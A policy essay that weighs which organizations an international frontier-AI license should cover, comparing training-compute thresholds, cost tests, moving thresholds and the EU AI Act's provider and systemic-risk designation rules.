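# Which organizations should need an international license to develop frontier AI: the criteria for coverage

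## What the license would be, and what a coverage rule has to do

Frontier AI loosely means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Since 2023 researchers, campaign groups and, lately, heads of government have argued that someone should check this work before it happens. Many of them want the checks to be based on an international agreement, because both the models and the harm they might do cross borders. Such an agreement could take the form of a license.

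A license is a permission that an organization must hold before it may lawfully do a specified activity. No treaty requires AI developers to hold an international license, and no international body has the power to grant or refuse one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the existing international initiatives and found that many rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. There are also many proposals, and some national and regional laws, most of which put lighter duties on certain developers than a license would.

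Turning a licensing proposal into law would require a coverage rule, the legal test that determines which organizations need the license. The rule contains one or more criteria, which are measurable features of an organization or its work, and usually a threshold, the value at which an organization becomes covered. For example, if a rule covers every company with annual revenue above $500 million, revenue is the criterion and $500 million is the threshold.

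### Licensing a developer, approving a model, controlling chips

AI approval rules can apply to the developer or to the product, much as a driving license covers a person and a roadworthiness certificate covers a car, though writers on AI policy often confuse the two. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on what American law would permit, describes "approval regulation" as a framework of licensing and certification that clears a product for development, production and marketing. The framework is modeled on the US agencies for aviation, food and drugs, and nuclear power, and the regulator mainly judges whether the product is safe enough.

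A license for a developer instead depends on whether the organization has security that would prevent theft of a model, tests competently, and has someone who can shut a system down. The attraction is that a regulator can assess all this before any model exists.

Chip control applies earlier, to the specialized processors that developers use to train models. A government can restrict who buys these chips, where they are kept or what runs on them. This stops developers who lack hardware, but by itself it does little about how developers with plenty of chips behave. In the proposals, chip control serves mainly as a threat to enforce some other rule.

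### Training runs, compute and FLOP

Nearly all the proposals set their thresholds by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the complete process in which computers adjust those numbers while working through data. The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation.

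*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example using the NVIDIA A100, a chip once standard for AI work that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, one A100 completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. To reach 10^25 FLOP, a frequently cited threshold, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week or 5,300 for ten weeks, and rather more in practice because chips rarely run at their rated speed. FLOP is the total number of operations, while FLOP per second is a speed. The two are easy to mix up because some rules use one and some the other.

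For scale, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train GPT-2 and about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much, to train GPT-4, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024).

### Whom the proposals would cover

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, comes closest to proposing a license in the strict sense. It calls on governments to turn their AI safety institutes into regulators with the power to license. A developer planning to train a model above 10^25 FLOP would need a training license and would have to present plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down. Cloud companies and data centers that operate above 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute license and would have to track their hardware and carry out know-your-customer checks. Firms that build on a licensed model would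 need an application license, which would be approved automatically if they add no significant capability. National regulators would issue all three licenses, so the scheme would become international only if many countries copied it.

The compute license covers much smaller operators than the training license does. A data center at the 10^17 FLOP per second threshold would have to run continuously at full speed for more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Most firms near that threshold could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time, so the license makes sense mainly as a way to monitor hardware.

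The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, wants to ban the largest training runs and license those in a range below them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. They considered government licensing of frontier development but rejected it because they think nobody, including regulators, knows how to align an advanced AI with human values. If they are right, regulators would have no sound basis for granting a license.

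*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a draft from the same camp that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts those limits into legal text. Each state would bind itself and "any entity within its jurisdiction", so a ministry, a university and a start-up would all face the same limits, with no exemption for size. The draft would set a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of a finished model, which includes any training of a model that predates the treaty. Clusters of more than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips could operate only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

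At the speed the drafters assign to an H100, 16 of them would take two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins, but only about a week to reach 10^22, where the duty to report begins. A small laboratory could therefore cross the reporting threshold on chips that no inspector monitors, so the ban looks much easier to enforce than the rules for the licensed zone.

Belfield, an academic at Cambridge, proposes an international regime built up from national rules. Developers would first notify their government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually might need approval for each run, much as they would for a rocket launch or a dangerous biological experiment. An International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonize the national rules, monitor compliance and perhaps conduct inspections. Belfield uses the 10^26 FLOP threshold that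 was in American policy at the time, and expects the regime to cover five to ten of the world's biggest companies. That expectation assumes that training runs stay enormously expensive. He concedes that his scenarios would be much less compelling if scaling stalled, or if better algorithms or training spread across many sites changed the economics.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of dealing directly with firms, at least by default. Each state's own regulator would oversee the developers on its territory, which should reassure governments that fear an international inspectorate would leak their companies' secrets. Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could stop supplying those states with chips. Enforcing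 these penalties could be a condition of certification, so a state that failed to enforce them would risk losing its own market access. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could begin without waiting for everyone else.

Certifying states still requires a coverage rule, which would be set in the international standards that a state must meet or, if those standards are vague, in each national law. The proposal also leaves out AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, which MIRI's draft would restrict too.

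Two well-known models show how far apart the thresholds are. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and Belfield's figure for GPT-4 is five times that.

| Proposal | Who would need permission | A new run the size of DeepSeek-R1 | A new run the size of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Developers planning a run above 10^25 FLOP | No training license | Training license |
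| Scher and colleagues | Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Belfield | Eventually, developers planning a run above about 10^26 FLOP | No prior notice, tests before release | No prior notice, tests before release |
| Trager and colleagues | Whoever the certified state's rules cover | Depends on the agreed standards | Depends on the agreed standards |

Proposals in the wider literature vary just as much. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed treaty thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, generally lower than those in national and EU rules. They attribute a threshold of 10^24 FLOP to Trager and colleagues. Some proposals add another threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models.

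Governments have so far addressed the idea only in general terms. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September, calls on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. It also asks UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission among the signatories. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no technical thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

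It doesn't mention licenses either. Testing before deployment is closer to approving a model than to licensing a developer, and it happens after training. Because the United States and China are not signatories, few of the leading developers are based in signatory countries. To bind the leading developers elsewhere, the signatories would also have to use access to their markets as leverage, which is roughly the approach Trager and colleagues describe.

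### Why coverage errors cost more under a license

A disclosure law requires a developer to publish or report certain things, such as its safety policy or a serious incident. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, is mainly a law of this kind. If its coverage rule misses a company it should cover, the public and the state lose some documents, and the legislature can fix the rule the following year. If the rule covers a company that poses no particular danger, that company pays for lawyers and paperwork but keeps training its models.

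Both mistakes are worse under a license. If the rule misses a developer, its training run starts without the prior review that the license was meant to ensure. Fixing the rule later does not undo the run, because by then the model exists and may have been released or stolen. Belfield observes that governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release.

A developer that the rule catches by mistake has to stop and wait. Under MIRI's draft treaty, for example, the developer's government would have to report the training run in advance, hand over all the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run would be approved by default, but the agency could extend that period as often as it liked, subject to appeal. A large company can plan around such delays, but one or two extensions could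 put a start-up with six months of money left out of business.

People who set the threshold in different places disagree partly about whether it is worse to miss a dangerous training run or to delay a harmless one. Scher and colleagues choose low thresholds because they think a threshold set too high could have a massive negative effect and nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Belfield wants to avoid low-risk runs being "unnecessarily caught and slowed". Many needless delays are justified if a single missed run could cause an irreversible catastrophe, but not if most harms are recoverable. Moving a threshold makes one mistake rarer and the other more common. A better criterion can reduce both, which is a reason to debate the criterion before the number.

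Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but would put less weight on them than a license does. They treat the threshold as an initial filter that triggers notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and they warn against using compute alone to decide which safety measures a developer must take. They do allow precautionary measures based on compute, provided that regulators can lift any that prove unnecessary. A license could fit within that allowance, but only if regulators reviewed applications quickly and readily approved developers whose work turned out to be harmless.

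### Five tests for a criterion

Heim and Koessler argue for training compute by listing the features that make it suitable for regulation. Most of these features can be used to test any criterion, and the first four tests here adapt them from models to organizations. The fifth comes from a weakness of compute that they acknowledge.

1. Does the criterion track risk? A license exists to catch dangerous work, so the feature that triggers it should rise and fall with the danger. Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy even here, since some models with high compute may cause little concern and some with low compute a lot.
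2. Does anyone know its value before the risky activity starts? A developer can estimate the compute of a run while planning it. The number of people who will use the model is anyone's guess until release.
3. Can outsiders check it? A regulator should not have to take the developer's word. Cloud providers, for example, can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing what the customer built.
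4. Is it hard to evade? The best criteria make evasion self-defeating: a developer that cuts its compute to stay under a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. Organizations have tricks that models lack, such as moving work into a separate company.
5. Does it stay accurate as firms and technology change? Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, so a fixed number slowly comes to mean something else. Firms also merge, split, grow and run out of money.

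Heim and Koessler list another advantage of compute: it rises with cost, so a rule based on it spares small developers. This advantage is more about who can bear the burden than about whether the rule covers the right organizations, but the two overlap in practice because a rule that overburdens small firms will soon lose political support.

The tests conflict. Heim and Koessler think that evaluations of a model's capabilities track risk better than compute does but are much harder to carry out. An auditor can check a company's revenue in its accounts, but revenue may be only loosely related to what the company is training. The second test is the strictest for a license, because permission has to come before the activity. A criterion that can be measured only once a model is finished cannot determine who may train that model, though it could determine who may release it or who needs a license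 for the next one.

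## Covering developers by their largest training run

The simplest coverage rule covers whoever trained a model using more operations than a set threshold. California has put a version of this rule into law. SB 53 applies to people who have "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and a frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

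Because of the word "initiated", a company becomes covered on the day a run starts, months before anyone can test the result. A license would have to apply even earlier, to anyone who plans to start a run above the threshold. That works only if people can tell how large a run will be before it starts.

Developers can estimate fairly well how much computation a training run uses. For language models, engineers commonly multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and leading models train on around 15 trillion tokens, according to Caputo (2025) in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. This gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates 3.8 × 10^25 for the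 same model. Heim and Koessler point out that developers have their own reasons to estimate accurately, because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars.

A cloud company can confirm to regulators how much computing power a customer rented, but some of the largest developers own their data centers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime can independently check by technical means whether a developer reported its compute accurately or disclosed every run.

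### Why 10^26

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more operations than that. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the threshold as designed for future models, since no publicly known model had reached it.

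Heim and Koessler explain the choice of threshold by the size of the largest models, which in mid-2024 had been trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A threshold within that range, such as the EU's 10^25, covers models that already exist. The American threshold was just above that range, on the reasoning that a model larger than any before it may have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen yet.

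The 10^26 threshold was a rough guess at how much compute the generation after GPT-4 would use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that no finding in the machine learning literature ties that amount of compute to catastrophic risk. The order treated the number as a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce defined technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but by then lawmakers had borrowed the number, and Belfield could describe it as the emerging standard.

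The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological data. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this made sense. Specialized biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many developers. Researchers also know much less about how ability in biology depends on compute. A license for general-purpose developers would probably have to leave such tools to other rules.

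### What goes into the sum

Developers first pretrain a model, which teaches it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. They then fine-tune it on smaller, specially prepared data, and increasingly put it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the good attempts. Everyone counts pretraining toward the size of a training run, but people disagree about whether to count the later stages.

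SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Heim and Koessler would count pretraining alone. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured pretraining, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the total (about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model). Companies other than the original developer also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so including fine-tuning would require a new count for each version.

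The argument that developers use too little compute after pretraining for it to count is weaker now. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry observers who put this work at 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute, and many expect the share to grow. As a compromise, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest ignoring fine-tuning until it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, roughly the point at which they find a measurable gain in performance.

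A broad count makes it unclear when a developer must apply for a license. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, which needs no license, and six months later wants to add enough reinforcement learning to pass 10^26. Drafters would have to decide whether the developer should have applied before pretraining, based on its plans, or need only apply before the additional training. If they choose the later date, the regulator won't receive an application until most of the training is done.

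Ball and Ramakrishnan list several more items that a counting rule would have to settle. One is synthetic data, or training examples written by another AI model. Producing it takes compute, and the EU's recitals include it in the total, but Orrick's description of SB 53 doesn't mention it. Another is compute used on work that fails. Large runs often crash and restart from a saved copy, so developers perform some operations twice. Developers also try experimental techniques that turn out to add nothing. Nobody can plan for a crash, so counting repeated work would remove some of the certainty that made compute attractive.

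Learning after release would be harder still to account for. If models come to update themselves continuously while people use them, a regulator that counted all the compute spent running a model would eventually cover almost any popular one, while a regulator that stopped counting at release would miss everything the model learned afterward. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a covered model that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. Counting compute can't settle whether the successor should be covered because the earlier model was.

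An invented example shows how much the counting rule matters. A developer trains one model and records the operations below. Rule A counts only the training that shaped the finished model, while Rule B counts all the computation the project used.

| Work | Operations (× 10^25) | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Pretraining repeated after a crash | 0.6 | – | 0.6 |
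| Producing synthetic data | 0.9 | – | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Total | 11.2 | 9.7 | 11.2 |
| Above 10^26? | | No | Yes |

The same company with the same model needs a license under Rule B and none under Rule A.

Heim and Koessler consider such details unimportant because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a developer's runs would grow from 9.7 to 11.2 in about five weeks. But Belfield expects frontier developers to make such runs only once or twice a year, so a developer whose run lands just under the threshold could stay outside the rule for a whole generation of models.

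A developer would have a reason to report a total just below the threshold. Toner and Fist, who summarized a series of workshops that two Washington think tanks held on the subject in 2023, compare the problem with American bank reporting. Financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers break large sums into smaller ones. Toner and Fist expect developers to find similar ways to lower their reported totals if much depends on them. A license requirement would give developers more reason to do this than a disclosure law does, because it can stop a project. The easiest remedy is probably a published counting rule that includes computation in doubtful cases.

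### The $100 million test in SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, combined the compute threshold with a minimum training cost. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a covered model had to use more than 10^26 operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would reasonably assess the cost using average market prices for cloud computing when training began. The bill would have required developers of covered models to submit safety plans and take reasonable care against mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

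Critics of Wiener's bill had complained that computing gets cheaper every year, so a threshold fixed at a number of operations would eventually cover ordinary companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan recount that the bill gained the cost test in response. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, at an hourly price they call rather optimistic. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test would already have been the harder of the two to meet. They also report that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. On that trend, the effective threshold would have risen without any vote, to about 2.9 × 10^26 operations after one doubling and 5.7 × 10^26 after two.

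That solves the problem the critics raised but worsens the one that better algorithms cause, since the same ability takes a smaller and cheaper run each year. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower a threshold as algorithms improve, and to raise it if the models it covers prove harmless or too many small developers fall under it. A cost test moves only with hardware prices, which have mostly raised the amount of compute needed to reach it.

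An earlier draft tried to account for better algorithms. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have covered new developers that reached that performance with less compute, but a developer would have had to predict its own test results to know whether the law applied. The final version dropped this provision.

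Under the final version, a company that fine-tuned another company's covered model also produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million, while fine-tuning with less compute produced only a derivative of the original. Any license would need a similar provision, or a company that adapted a licensed model for its customers might need its own license.

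Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he questioned whether regulation should be based on cost and number of computations rather than on a system's actual risks. The expert group he then asked for advice (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds imperfect but often necessary in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and advised lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric as well as updating the threshold's value.

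SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the training-cost test, and it uses company revenue to decide who has the heavier duties. According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's Department of Technology must advise lawmakers, from 2027, on redefining the law's scope.

### Models that gain ability without a larger run

The case for using compute rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall at a fairly regular rate as training compute and data increase. Heim and Koessler caution that more compute is only loosely associated with lower error, lower error with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk.

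Another way to make models more capable appeared in September 2024, shortly before Newsom's veto, when OpenAI released o1. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason at length before answering, and nearly every other leading developer soon copied the method. The model's performance improves with inference compute, the computing used to run a model rather than train it. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, and Epoch AI thinks that it and two successors, o3-mini and o4-mini, probably used fewer than 10^25 operations in training.

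Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than the most economical amount usually lets a developer cut training compute by a factor of about 100. A model trained with 10^24 operations could therefore sometimes match one trained with 10^26, though each answer would take far more compute. But *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times more inference compute until researchers had worked out how to apply it.

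A developer can also stay under the threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gains much of the larger one's ability without repeating its training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model in such ways can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. They propose that regulators adjust the compute count to reflect the saving, which would make the count an estimate rather than a measurement.

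*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* finds serious problems with adding inference to the total, because coverage would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. Its alternative is a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations of pretraining, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. This would cover DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, but also the models of many companies with no frontier ambitions, now that this kind of training is routine. Lawmakers have not taken up any of this. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing compute-threshold regimes and found that none of them attaches a duty to inference.

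These problems weaken a license for developers less than a rule about models. OpenAI would need a license if it planned one run above 10^26, however many small models it released, and the license could then cover everything it trains. It would miss companies that only make small runs or that distill other companies' models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples come from OpenAI, which an organization-wide license would probably cover anyway, so DeepSeek is a better example of the gap.

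A larger training run also doesn't always produce a much better model. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. Caputo also worries about the supply of usable text, which one estimate puts at around 300 trillion tokens worldwide, only about twenty times what a leading model uses. He warns that if developers turn from pretraining to other methods, many more companies could compete at the frontier, though he acknowledges that people in the field disagree about whether pretraining has reached its limits.

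### How many models pass a fixed threshold

A fixed compute threshold misses some capable models and covers more models every year as training costs fall. By Heim and Koessler's figures, a training run of 10^26 operations that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $35 million in 2026 and about $17.5 million by late 2028.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would pass each threshold. They projected the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. They assumed 40 percent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest used about 90 percent of the training compute.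 The ranges below come from a thousand simulations with varied assumptions, and should contain the true number nine times out of ten if the forecasting model is right.

| By the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

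The counts are cumulative, and each year adds more models than the year before. Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its range, but they had drawn the pattern from those same years. Their data cover only notable models, so they think their medians are probably too low.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives similar numbers, with about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure ranges from 61 if investment stalls to 528 if it booms. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used independent data.

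Developments since then are harder to establish. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 includes 33 but stops in mid-2025. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch labels speculative. In September 2026 Epoch still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch estimates that the largest runs grow fivefold a year over the long run, which would have put the largest near 2.5 × 10^27 by the summer of 2026. Somebody may have trained such a model without disclosing its size, or developers may have used the compute for something else. Transformer reports heavy spending on experiments to make training more efficient. If developers did use the compute elsewhere, the forecasts for 10^26 may be too high.

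When a developer publishes too little, Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores, as it has to for many of these figures. When it tested this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. If that is an underestimate by the average factor, the true figure is 1.4 × 10^26, so outsiders couldn't say with confidence whether OpenAI had crossed the American threshold by early 2025. A regulator would need the developers' own records.

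These are counts of models, but a license covers organizations, which are far fewer. The 33 models on Epoch's list come from twelve developers, including eight from OpenAI and six from Google. Growth in the number of models would therefore overstate growth in the number of licenses, though not necessarily in the number of training runs to inspect. Kumar and Manning warn that governments will have to add capacity or else lighten duties and exclude some models. Excluding models is simple enough under a disclosure law, but under a license it means letting some developers go ahead without review.

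### A threshold that moves with the largest run

Kumar and Manning would instead define the threshold relative to the largest model trained so far. A regulator might, for example, identify the largest existing model every three months and cover any new run that used at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028 in their median case. Covering runs within a factor of about three of the largest would include 6 to 8 models a year, and widening that to a factor of about thirty would include 20 to 24. An agency could use these forecasts to plan its staffing.

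Grok 4 is the largest known training run, so the tenfold rule gives a threshold of 5 × 10^25, half the American threshold of 10^26. For now, the moving threshold would cover more developers than the American one, but it would become more lenient once someone trained a model above 10^27.

The main objection is that a moving threshold can exempt a company whose models are as dangerous as before. Suppose a company needs a license for runs of 2 × 10^26. If a rival trains a model with 3 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26 and the company no longer needs a license. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. Toner and Fist had earlier drawn the same distinction, between models above some level of danger and models whose capabilities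 are new and unknown. They favored the moving definition because governments mostly needed to find out what the newest models could do.

A moving threshold seems right for a law meant to gather information. A license, though, is meant to prevent harm, and a model that could help somebody build a weapon doesn't become safe when a better model comes out, unless defenses have improved. A moving threshold also requires somebody to know the size of the largest training run, which companies often keep secret. An agency could collect the figures in confidence and publish only the resulting threshold, but until it did, developers could not tell whether they needed a license.

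### The argument from timing

Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of these faults but reply that the alternatives come too late. Heim and Koessler argue that the initial filter must be easy to measure and available early, which currently rules out risk estimates and capability tests. A regulator that knows the size of a run beforehand can also require protection against theft during the run.

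Heim and Koessler also claim that compute is harder to game than a benchmark score, which a developer could lower without giving up much real ability. This was more convincing in 2024, when they thought it unlikely that improvements after pretraining would let a model skip several generations of scaling. Reasoning models have since weakened the claim but not refuted it. *Beyond Training* still recommends using training compute to identify models that might be highly capable, but not to govern what happens to them afterward.

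Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticize compute thresholds, say that nobody has devised a model-based trigger that tracks ability and risk more closely than compute does, and that other technical properties might be even harder to define in law. They conclude that regulators should look at the company instead of the model. Compute has an advantage over tests of the finished model because a company plans its training run before starting it. A criterion based on spending shares that advantage, since the company's budget also exists before the run begins.

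## How the EU identifies providers of general-purpose models

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers a company as a provider because of a model it brings to market, regardless of the size of its budget or workforce. SB 53 instead covers a company from the day it starts a large enough training run, whatever it later does with the model.

*Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines a provider as any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed for it, and "places it on the market" under its own name or brand, even if it charges nothing. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A five-person start-up in Canada that sells Europeans access to its own model is therefore a provider, while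 a bank with 100,000 employees that only uses other companies' models is not.

Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models, must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks. The Act is not a licensing law, because providers don't need permission to start training. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect models, block them from the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

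### One firm's path through the rules

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out its interpretation of the AI Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that has "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. Because that is hard to measure, the European Commission added an indicative test. A model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A sixty-person firm that trains a chatbot model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and sells access to it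 in Europe would therefore probably count as a provider of a general-purpose model.

Training compute alone doesn't determine whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold but isn't general-purpose, because its task is narrow. A broadly capable model is general-purpose even if it falls below the threshold. The firm's chatbot is clearly general-purpose, so the firm becomes a provider with the basic duties.

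The firm plans to train its next, larger model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, using 8 × 10^24 in pretraining and 4 × 10^24 in reinforcement learning. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities.

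The firm must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross that threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before pretraining starts, since they have to reserve the computing power in advance. The estimate need only be accurate to within 30 percent, so a firm that estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith could use 1.04 × 10^25 and cross the threshold without having notified anyone. The Commission asks firms below the threshold to keep monitoring their totals for as long as the model exists, because it treats anything a firm later does to its own model as further development of that model.

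Along with the notification, the firm may argue that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk. It would support this with benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and ideally with a description of the model's design and data. The firm bears the burden of proof. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still has the risks they are meant to reduce. The duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If it accepts, they end when the firm hears the decision, but the firm has to notify again if the facts change substantially.

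The firm in this example would have a decent case. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about forty times as much compute as the firm's model. The rebuttal therefore works partly like a moving threshold and has the same weakness as a basis for licensing.

Under *Article 52* in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria listed in Annex XIII to the Act. The EU could use this power to cover a small but capable model like o1-mini. The provider's extra duties start when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months the provider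 can ask for a reassessment, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons". If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

The Commission can also designate a model if the firm crosses the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations without notifying it. It can fine the firm, and the firm's duties then apply from the date it crossed the threshold. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

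In a licensing system, designation would usually come too late for the model that prompted it, because the Commission needs evidence of what a model can do or how widely people use it.

### Firms that modify someone else's model

Many firms start with another company's model and train it further. The Commission treats such a firm as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

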